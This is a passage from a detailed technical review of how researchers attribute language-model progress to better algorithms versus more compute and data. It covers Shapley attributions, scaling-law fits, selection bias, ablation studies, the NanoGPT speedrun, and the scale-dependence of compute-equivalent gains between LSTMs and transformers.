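ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 are networks from the mid-2010s. BiT-L and ViT-e are later and much larger Google models that trained on many more images. (The published table lists the fall in error from AlexNet to ResNet50 as 23.7 points, but its other rows imply about 13.8, so the figure is probably a misprint.)

Across the eleven comparisons, the share attributed to algorithms ranges from 25% to 71%. It is highest when both models are early and lowest when developers greatly expanded compute and data between the two models. The summary that algorithms and compute were about equally important averages over quite different periods.

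The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 60% to 61%. The shares move by less than three points, which is reassuring because the choice of unit can change an attribution. But the same equation supplied the missing combinations both times, so this check could not reveal an error in that equation.

The data terms are the least certain part of that equation. Without extra constraints, about 5% of the refits produced unrealistic values for the effect of data, so Erdil and Besiroglu added a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The estimated yearly improvement in the use of data, 0.019, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

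A simpler method, which doesn't need the equation, is to pick one level of accuracy and track the least compute that reaches it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. But the answer depends heavily on the chosen level. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.7 months for 88%. The second is so short because old methods need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%.

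### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They collected results on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 231 models had all the information they needed. Their equation starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and lets each error term shrink by a constant proportion every year:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

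N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. The coefficients a and b measure how fast better algorithms reduce the error from limited size and from limited training. Ho and colleagues left out the floor E because they could not determine it from their data.

The March 2024 preprint estimated α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. With these values, a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α), or 1.06, and the tokens by e^(b/β), or 2.46. Effective compute grows by the product of the two, a factor of 2.6 a year, and so doubles every 8.7 months, close to the published median of 8.4 months.

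The constant yearly rate is an assumption. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time did almost as well as the one they chose. In those versions, the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the training run. It is therefore hard to tell from the historical record whether progress helped small and large models equally, and estimates for combinations nobody trained depend heavily on the answer.

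#### The 22,000-fold figure

Both the preprint and the version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later that year report the 22,000-fold gain. It comes from extending the yearly rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, and corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.5 months. The two versions' preferred estimates of the doubling time are different, and small differences compound over nine years. The preprint's estimate of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400-fold, while the NeurIPS version's estimate of 6.1 months would give more than 200,000-fold.

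No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that early researchers had no reason to train their models with huge amounts of compute. They also caution that the 22,000-fold figure ignores how the value of an innovation changes with scale. Their work does not establish that a very small modern model could match an old one that used 22,000 times the compute.

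They compare this figure with a roughly millionfold increase in physical training compute. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute and physical compute for 58%.

#### Two versions of the same attribution

Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for the fall in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In both versions of the paper, they summarise the results as 5 to 40% for algorithms and 60 to 95% for scaling models and datasets. The preprint divides the algorithmic share into parameter efficiency and data efficiency, which the table below adds together. In the NeurIPS version, they give only data efficiency, explaining that parameter efficiency almost always contributes 0%. Each cell gives the preprint's percentage first and the NeurIPS percentage second.

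| | More parameters | More data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7 / 16.9 | 46.5 / 40.4 | 40.8 / 43.8 |
| RNN to transformer (2018) | 40.8 / 48.1 | 26.3 / 20.6 | 32.9 / 32.1 |
| RNN to GPT-2 (2019) | 42.9 / 47.7 | 32.5 / 20.1 | 24.6 / 32.9 |
| RNN to GPT-3 (2021) | 48.6 / 50.2 | 32.4 / 26.0 | 18.9 / 24.4 |
| RNN to Gopher (2021) | 48.4 / 54.8 | 29.8 / 24.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 |
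| LSTM to transformer | 79.3 / 82.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.8 / 17.9 |
| LSTM to GPT-2 | 65.8 / 72.1 | 21.2 / 16.1 | 13.0 / 12.1 |
| LSTM to GPT-3 | 64.1 / 69.9 | 25.2 / 20.0 | 10.7 / 10.3 |
| LSTM to Gopher | 63.2 / 68.8 | 22.3 / 17.6 | 14.5 / 13.9 |
| Transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7 / 56.8 | 46.3 / 38.2 | 4.9 / 5.0 |
| Transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8 / 63.1 | 35.9 / 29.7 | 7.2 / 7.4 |
| Transformer to Gopher | 56.1 / 61.9 | 31.1 / 25.4 | 12.8 / 12.9 |

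In the newer version, the share for more parameters rises in every row, and the share for more data falls in every row but one, where it is zero in both versions. These changes largely offset each other, so the share for algorithms moves by three percentage points or less in ten of the twelve rows. The exceptions are the comparisons of the RNN (recurrent neural network, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with GPT-2, where the algorithms share rises from 25% to 33%, and with GPT-3, where it rises from 19% to 24%.

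The stability of the split between algorithms and scale is surprising because the estimated doubling time fell by more than a quarter between the two versions. A doubling time is a ratio of two fitted coefficients, a yearly trend and a scaling exponent, so it can change a lot while the equation's predictions for actual models stay much the same. The split is more robust than the estimated rate of progress, but it is still rough. The NeurIPS version describes the percentages as illustrative because they come from point estimates without uncertainty ranges.

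Several NeurIPS rows add up to more than 100%, by as much as 1.1 points, which is more than rounding can explain. This is probably because the omitted share for parameter efficiency was slightly negative, as if newer methods made somewhat worse use of each parameter.

### What the calendar cannot separate

In the comparison between the LSTM and the transformer, algorithms receive 21% of the gain in the preprint and 18% in the NeurIPS version. These shares do not measure the contribution of the transformer architecture, because the equation is the same for every architecture. With the preprint's estimates, any two years of progress reduce the data term by about 7% and the parameter term by less than 1%. If the 2018 model had been another LSTM of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, algorithms would have received the same share.

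The row therefore measures two years of average progress. If the transformer caused a sudden jump in progress, the fit spreads that jump over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, along with every other improvement, including better training data. Ho and colleagues had to add a separate term to estimate the transformer's gain.

They also tested whether the pace of progress changed at some date. When they split the record at the start of 2017, progress was much faster afterwards. With other cut-off years between 2016 and 2020, the difference was usually small. The test had little statistical power, so it neither establishes nor rules out a jump.

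The evidence for dividing progress between parameter efficiency and data efficiency is weaker still. Neither yearly trend is statistically significant, with 95% ranges of −0.058 to 0.032 for a and −0.002 to 0.080 for b. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 1,000 random resamples of the data, high values of a came with low values of b, and their sum was positive in 95% of the refits. The data thus support the conclusion that models improved over time, but they provide little basis for choosing between better use of parameters and better use of data, even though the preprint reports the two in separate columns.

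### When good algorithms affect the choice of scale

Even a much larger dataset would not fix another problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the equation gives every laboratory the same algorithms in a given year, although some are ahead of others. A laboratory learns how good its methods are from small experiments before it decides how large a model to train, so scale depends partly on the quality of the algorithms, which the dataset does not record.

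Whitfill works through a simplified case in which only training data limits performance:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt − βε

Here ε, which is not observed, is how far a laboratory's algorithmic quality is above or below the average for that year. The annual rate of algorithmic progress is b/β, the yearly trend divided by the effect of data. Fitting the equation without ε gives the right answer only if ε is unrelated to the amount of data.

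Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, perhaps because the same engineering skill produces both. Their models' low losses come partly from the methods, but the fit attributes all of the advantage to data. It therefore overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress.

The opposite is also plausible. A laboratory with excellent algorithms may release the leading model with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more, while a competitor with worse algorithms tries to catch up by scaling. Big datasets then look less useful than they are, so the fit underestimates β and overstates algorithmic progress. The bias shifts credit between algorithms and scale in an attribution, and nobody can determine its direction from the published record alone.

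To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the actual dataset sizes and dates collected by Ho and colleagues, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate averaged 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend on how much hidden quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

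Whitfill also cites evidence from experiments that kept the algorithms fixed. They found a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. If selection explains the whole gap, algorithmic progress is overstated by a factor of about nine. He calls this a first-pass argument, since the two studies differ in many other ways.

One such difference is that the exponent of 0.37 applies only to the reducible loss, the part above a fixed floor, while the main equation of Ho and colleagues has no floor and describes the total loss. Under the corrected scaling law, doubling Gopher's training tokens would remove 22% of the data term but lower the total loss by only about 1.5%. An equation for the total loss would therefore have a small exponent even without selection. However, Ho and colleagues obtained similar exponents when they added a floor. They suggest that most of their models fall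 in a range of compute where large and small exponents are hard to tell apart. The factor of nine is therefore a weak measure of selection bias, though such bias remains a serious possibility.

Whitfill's remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute or the algorithm. If that isn't possible, a researcher could look for an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had but not the quality of their methods.

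### Explaining why models differ

The more recent *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also combines Shapley values with published results, but it divides a different quantity. It analyses the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its equation predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from a model's training compute, release period and developer. The "secret sauce" is the part of the prediction that depends on the developer.

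The players in the Shapley calculation are compute, the developer and the shared progress of the field. The calculation divides R², the fraction of the variation in scores that the equation explains, among these three factors. For each set of factors S, v(S) is the R² of an equation that uses only those factors. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, and the developer and shared progress together explained about a fifth. The other 47% was specific to individual models.

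These percentages measure how much each source explains the differences in scores between models, not how much it contributed to improvement over time. For example, if every developer adopts an innovation at once, so that all the models in a sample have it, the innovation explains none of the variation between them, even if it made every one of them much better.

The estimated shares also depend on the mix of models in the sample. Here, a model at the 95th percentile for compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th percentile. Shared progress over the period was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute, which is substantial but small compared with that spread. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from major developers, the share for compute rose to 45%, although the history of the technology was the same.

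The same equation can also break down progress over time. Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the sample, scored 30%, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last part, scored 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain, while shared progress contributed 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. Effects specific to the two models subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. These amounts do not depend on the order in which the factors are considered, because the equation adds them.

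That conclusion relies heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs and acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. If the true figure were ten times lower and the rest of the equation stayed the same, 0.8 of the 2.5 would move from compute to model-specific effects. Scale remained the main driver at the frontier when they repeated the analysis without these estimates.

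Comparing the smallest models that reach a given score, rather than the best models, gives nearly the opposite answer. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% went from about 10²³·¹ FLOPs to 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction to which shared progress and the developer contributed about equally. The answers differ because this comparison selects for efficiency, while comparing the best models reflects the enormous growth in compute.

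### Newer evidence on compute and algorithms

The 2022 and 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest. Ho and colleagues covered the initial training of language models up to 2023 and excluded later steps that can make a trained model more useful, such as fine-tuning and prompting it to reason step by step. These steps have since become much more important. In the data that Epoch AI compiled for the *Rosetta Stone* study of December 2025, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

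The study covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Few models take all the same tests, and old tests become too easy, so the researchers fitted a single scale of capability to 1,324 scores. A model's predicted score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Capability then depends on training compute F through a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

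The coefficient k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from groups of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. This improves on earlier work because, within such a group, more compute does not come with better algorithms. It also answers part of Whitfill's objection, if the recipes really were the same.

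Only three groups, each of four models from Meta's Llama series, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The estimates are very uncertain, ranging across the three groups from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction a year. Taken alone, the first two groups give factors of five and four, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, because larger Llama 3.1 models gained less from their extra compute. The researchers were suspicious of that group but found no good reason to exclude it.

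The results also imply that algorithms accounted for roughly half of progress, or slightly more. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3. But the range for algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could be anywhere from about a fifth to about nine tenths. The equation also assumes that better algorithms save the same factor of compute at every scale, which the researchers had too little data to test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" for such reasons, but concludes that almost all the evidence points to very fast progress.

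On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

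Kaplan's statement is worth taking seriously because Anthropic knows how much compute its models used and how good its unpublished methods are, both of which outside researchers have to estimate or ignore. The statement is less precise than a published attribution because it gives no percentage and no rule for dividing the gain. The evidence about compute also comes from only one company.

It also fits poorly with the finding that scale accounted for the whole gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The choice of models may partly explain this. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. When they included them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Their data also end in March 2025. There is no such conflict with Ho and colleagues, since compute could easily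 have mattered more from 2012 to 2023 and algorithms more afterward.

All of these attributions count only the compute used to train the models and leave out the compute used for the experiments through which researchers discover better methods. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so part of the gain credited to algorithms also depended on having a lot of compute.

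## Estimating contributions by training models with parts removed

Whitfill's remedy for selection bias was to run experiments in which the researcher chooses each model's algorithm. An ablation does this for one component at a time. It can also separate the effects of innovations that arrived in the same year, which an equation with only a yearly trend cannot.

### From training runs to a compute-equivalent gain

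To measure the gain from one component, a researcher chooses a target loss and finds how much compute the modern model needs to reach it. The researcher then replaces the component with its predecessor, retunes the learning rate (the size of training's adjustments to the parameters) and finds how much compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss. The gain is the second amount divided by the first.

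Gundlach and colleagues ran these tests on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to train by the 6ND formula. Every version has to reach the target loss, so they set it at 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, so these models are very weak. They tried three learning rates for each version, and others if the default was not the best.

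| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalisation | Before each operation | After each operation | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine decay | Inverse square root | under 1.05 |

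Normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, and an optimiser uses the model's errors to adjust its parameters. SGD uses the same step size for every parameter, while AdamW adapts it to each one.

None of these changes doubled efficiency. The table may understate the importance of some, because normalisation and learning-rate schedules also stabilise training, and a test at a single small size doesn't measure the benefit of making larger runs possible. The models also processed only 128 tokens at a time. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encodings to depend on sequence length, since developers designed them partly for longer texts.

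### Do the gains multiply?

To measure joint gains, Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM and with a "Retro" transformer, in which they undid every change in the table above except the optimiser:

| | Product of separate gains | Joint gain, from fitted curves | Joint gain, from individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

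Multiplying the separate gains overestimates the joint gain in both rows, but the second row adds little evidence. Its prediction is 3.55 times the gain from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, so that gain must be about 6.1. Dividing the measured 7.9 by 1.33 gives 5.9 for the same step, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the later refinements.

Adding one modern component to the Retro transformer would directly test the Model T explanation. If the explanation is right, the component should help less there than removing it from the modern transformer hurts.

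Unequal tuning could have a similar effect. For the fitted curves, the researchers tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, separately for each architecture. They ran a much smaller search for the models with only one component changed, so those models' settings may have been further from the best ones. This would make the separate gains look too large even if the components did not interact.

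The size of the interaction also depends on whether the researchers use fitted curves or individual runs, because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Near a loss of 5.3 on the fitted transformer curve, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes almost 40% more compute.

This choice also changes the attribution. The step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer has a log share of 86% of the total gain at this scale when calculated from the fitted curves, but 44% when calculated from the individual runs.

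### Adding components to an older model

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, first used published results to estimate the gain from each innovation separately. They approximated training compute as active parameters multiplied by training steps. For example, they credited rotary encodings with a 1.7-fold gain because a model with 65 million parameters had matched one with 110 million after the same number of steps.

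For the transformer, they used translation results from 2017. The basic transformer matched or beat the best earlier English-to-French system with about 23 times less compute. A larger transformer performed about as well as a group of convolutional networks that used 52 times as much compute. From these comparisons they estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain, though it is unclear how well translation results carry over to predicting text.

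Gundlach and colleagues found that estimates from papers introducing an innovation tend to be significantly larger than those from later papers that compare several methods. The two teams disagree most about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7 to 11, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at no more than about 2. The figure of 11 comes from comparing the training time of DeepSeek-V3 with that of Llama 3.1 405B, but Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways.

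They also ran experiments with nanoGPT, an open-source program for training small models similar to GPT-2. They added innovations to a baseline model instead of removing them from a modern one. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for full training. They calculated the gain by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps the new version took to reach the baseline's final loss. If the new version never reached that loss, they used its best loss as the target for both models.

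| Added to the baseline | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encodings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Here the gains do nearly multiply. Multiplying the first three gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured joint gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the strong joint result points to cooperation between the components, but the joint gains are slightly below the products, so any interaction is a small overlap.

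This doesn't contradict the results for the Retro transformer, because the two joint tests share only one change, rotary encodings, and one team added components while the other removed them.

FlashAttention gives a rough idea of the noise. It changes how a GPU carries out the attention calculation but not the mathematical result, so its true FLOP gain should be a factor of 1. The measured factor of 1.06 suggests that differences of several percent can arise by chance. FlashAttention also shortened training from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, but a count of FLOPs leaves out this benefit.

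The results for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, are harder to trust. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a best loss of 3.418, clearly better than the baseline's 3.542. By the researchers' definition, the gain should then be at least 1, but they report 0.96. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the attention calculation, has the same problem to a lesser degree. These two results are therefore weak evidence for the claim that such methods begin to help as models grow.

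### Tuning and the credit for new methods

If a researcher tunes a new method carefully and leaves the old one with poor settings, the new method gets credit for the tuning. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that this had often happened with optimisers. Several papers had claimed that a new optimiser was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of them used an AdamW recipe from GPT-3 as the baseline, and changing only its learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast.

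Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

Suppose a new optimiser is really 1.3 times as efficient as a well-tuned baseline, but the baseline in the experiment wastes half its compute. The measured gain is then 2.6 times, and on a log scale the optimiser gets 3.6 times the credit it should. If the total gain is fixed, this extra credit reduces the shares of the other contributors.

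Using the same settings for both methods can still bias the comparison, because each may work best with different ones. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, an optimiser fairly similar to AdamW, worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters during training) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, warns that reusing AdamW's settings can put a new method at an unfair disadvantage. It recommends a comparable tuning budget for each optimiser and lists nine groups of settings to tune for AdamW alone.

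An ablation usually puts the older component at a disadvantage, because the rest of the recipe was developed without it. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD when the batch size, the number of text passages processed before each update, was above 128. They measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW at a batch size of 64, using settings recommended for SGD by Srećković and colleagues, who found only a very small gap between the two optimizers with the right settings. AdamW's estimated contribution could therefore be close to zero or very large, depending on the batch size.

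Old recommendations can also mislead. In a small LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues tried a published recipe for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With the learning rate tuned for both, the loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On their fitted LSTM curve, closing that gap would take about eight times as much compute. Had they kept the recommended setting, this error alone would have been about as large as the measured gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer.

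The result also depends on when in training the models are compared. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimisers change during that period. Comparing a finished run with one that is still partway through can therefore be misleading. The nanoGPT experiments of Sanderson and colleagues may have this problem, since they compare the finished baseline with a new version at the point where it first reaches the baseline's final loss.

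### Crediting each change when it arrives

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

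Each record's contribution is the previous best time divided by the new one. Because this method credits changes in historical order, the contributions multiply exactly to the total speed-up. METR grouped the contributions by the origin of the idea. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented during the contest 1.6-fold. On a log scale, imported ideas account for 55% of the total speed-up and inventions for 14%.

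*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), by the lead author of the ablation study, groups the records by type of change instead. Architecture had the largest share. Every entry is a transformer, so "architecture" here means changes such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers. Gundlach had the AI model Claude choose a single category for each record and then spot-checked the results. Many records combine several changes, so one category often gets credit for others as well.

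The contest's starting code resembles GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so Gundlach treats the roughly 30-fold gain as seven years of progress, or a factor of 1.6 a year. At this rate, the gain from 2019 to 2023 would be 6.8-fold, but the ablation study found only a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun improvements would not work in larger models, that contestants have tuned their code too closely to this one task, and that the ablation study probably missed some innovations.

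Historical order also affects the credit for individual ideas. The Muon optimiser arrived with the third record, and developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have since adopted it. It gets credit only for the time it saved when it was introduced, not for later gains that depend on it. METR also notes that the history of records leaves out failed ideas, so we cannot use it to tell how much effort each success required.

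The contribution measured when a component is added can become out of date. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents competed on a separate track, where they could change only the optimiser and related settings and had to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents kept adding components and rarely tested whether the earlier ones still helped. When one agent removed components one at a time and retuned some settings, it found that several were now doing harm. Dropping them saved about 20 steps and led to a record of 2,930 steps. A historical attribution would still credit those components with the gains measured when they were added.

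The agents also sometimes tested a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate and abandoned it too soon. They may have dropped SOAP too early, for example, and a version of it was later part of the best recipes.

### The cost of testing every combination

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the result for every combination of contributors. If the placement and type of normalisation count separately, the modern and Retro transformers differ in five ways, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Gundlach and colleagues tested seven of them: the modern transformer, the five versions with one change undone, and the Retro transformer. A single ablation measures a component's marginal contribution when it is added last, and with five components this contribution has a weight of one fifth in the average that gives the Shapley value.

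Fitting a curve to each combination would take longer. Each of Gundlach and colleagues' full scaling experiments took about 12 hours, so 32 of them would take 16 days if they ran one after another. Ten components would need 1,024 experiments, or about 17 months.

Researchers have already moved from studying single changes to studying combinations of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. *HyperSHAP* (2025) replaces ablations that switch settings one after another with a calculation over all possible subsets, to capture how the settings interact.

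The usual way to reduce the cost is to sample some of the possible orders at random. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace the method to a 1960 analysis of the US electoral college, and *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and colleagues with extending it to cooperative games in general in 2009. It works as follows:

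1. Draw a random order of the contributors.
2. Start with the old model, add the contributors one at a time in that order, and measure the result after each addition.
3. Record the change at each step as that contributor's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each contributor's results.

One order with n contributors needs n + 1 measurements and gives a marginal contribution for each. The old and new models are the same in every order, so each further order adds at most n − 1 measurements. With ten contributors, 20 orders need at most 182 combinations instead of 1,024. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. Halving it would take 80 orders and up to 722 combinations, so with ten contributors the saving soon disappears as more precision is needed.

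Choosing the orders carefully can help more. Mitchell and colleagues tested a method that pairs each order with its reverse. If contributors interact only in pairs, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, apart from noise in the training runs. Each contributor is credited with its interaction with each partner in only one of the two orders, which averages to half. This needs only 2n combinations, or ten for the five transformer refinements. A second pair of orders would check the assumption, because both pairs should give the same answer if it holds.

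Most evidence that these methods work comes from problems where each measurement takes little compute. Mitchell and colleagues used them to explain the predictions of models that already existed. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses Bayesian experimental design to choose the most informative combinations to measure next, but its hyperparameter tests relied on low-compute models that predict the outcome of a training run.

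For small language models, even the full calculation is now feasible. Prime Intellect's agents carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using roughly 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 per run. At that rate, testing all 1,024 combinations of ten components with three learning rates each would take about 4,300 GPU-hours. But if each run took 10²³ FLOPs, running each combination just once would take about 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly 200 times the compute used to train Gopher.

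## Choosing the reference compute and the reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on models that took about 10¹⁵ FLOPs to train. For 2023 they assume a frontier training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly ten million times as much. A gain measured on the small models applies to the large ones only if it doesn't change with compute.

### Why one multiplier is not enough

On a log-log plot, a power law between reducible loss and training compute is a straight line, and its exponent sets the slope. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the horizontal distance between its line and the old method's line. If the lines are parallel, that distance is the same at every loss, and one number describes the gain. If the new line is steeper, the distance grows as the loss falls, so any single number is correct at only one loss.

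Gundlach and colleagues define the gain from an older algorithm to a newer one as a function of compute, f(C). The newer algorithm needs compute C/f(C) to perform as well as the older one does with compute C. A change is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f varies with C.

Suppose the old method's reducible loss is a × C^(−p) and the new method's is b × C^(−q). Setting the two losses equal gives:

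old compute = (a/b)^(1/p) × (new compute)^(q/p)

If p and q are equal, the old method always needs the same multiple of the new method's compute. If q is larger than p, the multiple grows in proportion to (new compute)^(q/p − 1). Because frontier compute budgets are so large, even a small difference between the exponents changes the multiple a great deal.

### The scaling experiments

To find the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters, and "Retro" and modern transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They trained all the models on C4, a large collection of web pages, with 40 tokens per parameter. This is twice the usual 20, but the surplus does little harm because they used the losses from the whole of each training run. A run that is too long still passes through the best loss for each compute budget, which a shorter run might not reach.

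After tuning each architecture separately, the researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best losses from 10¹⁶ FLOPs upwards:

| | Reducible loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Retro transformer | about 75 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

Most of the change in slope comes from replacing the LSTM with the Retro transformer. The later refinements and the choice of optimiser hardly affect the slope. Transformers trained with SGD improved with compute at about the same rate as those trained with AdamW.

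The gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The 29-fold figure already involves some extrapolation. By the fitted curves, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to reach a loss of 4.4, but according to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments in the first version of the study stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

The extrapolated gain from the transformer is about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017, when the architecture appeared. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated 20- to 50-fold from translation results at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs. In their March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues estimate a single multiplier of 7.2 for the transformer, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7, although Gundlach and colleagues quote the study as finding 60.

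### Whose budget is fixed

"The gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs" is ambiguous because the two architectures need different amounts of compute to reach the same loss, and the figure could refer to either one.

If the LSTM has that budget, its reducible loss is about 1.31. The Retro transformer reaches the same loss with about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the gain is roughly 230-fold. If the transformer has the budget, its reducible loss is about 0.81. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match that, so the gain is roughly 1,400-fold.

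The two readings differ at every scale, and the difference grows with compute:

| Fixed budget (FLOPs) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Retro transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 13 |
| 10¹⁸ | 22 | 61 |
| 10¹⁹ | 39 | 130 |
| 10²⁰ | 69 | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 230 | 1,400 |

Gundlach and colleagues report a 1,309-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs for a transformer with the best split between parameters and data. The exponents differ so little that rounding in the published coefficients matters. Allowing for that rounding, the gain is between 135 and 400 if the LSTM's budget is fixed, and between 620 and 3,200 if the transformer's is. The published figure is therefore consistent only with fixing the transformer's budget. But in their definition of the gain function, C is the older algorithm's budget, so a reader who applied it literally would expect a gain of about 230.

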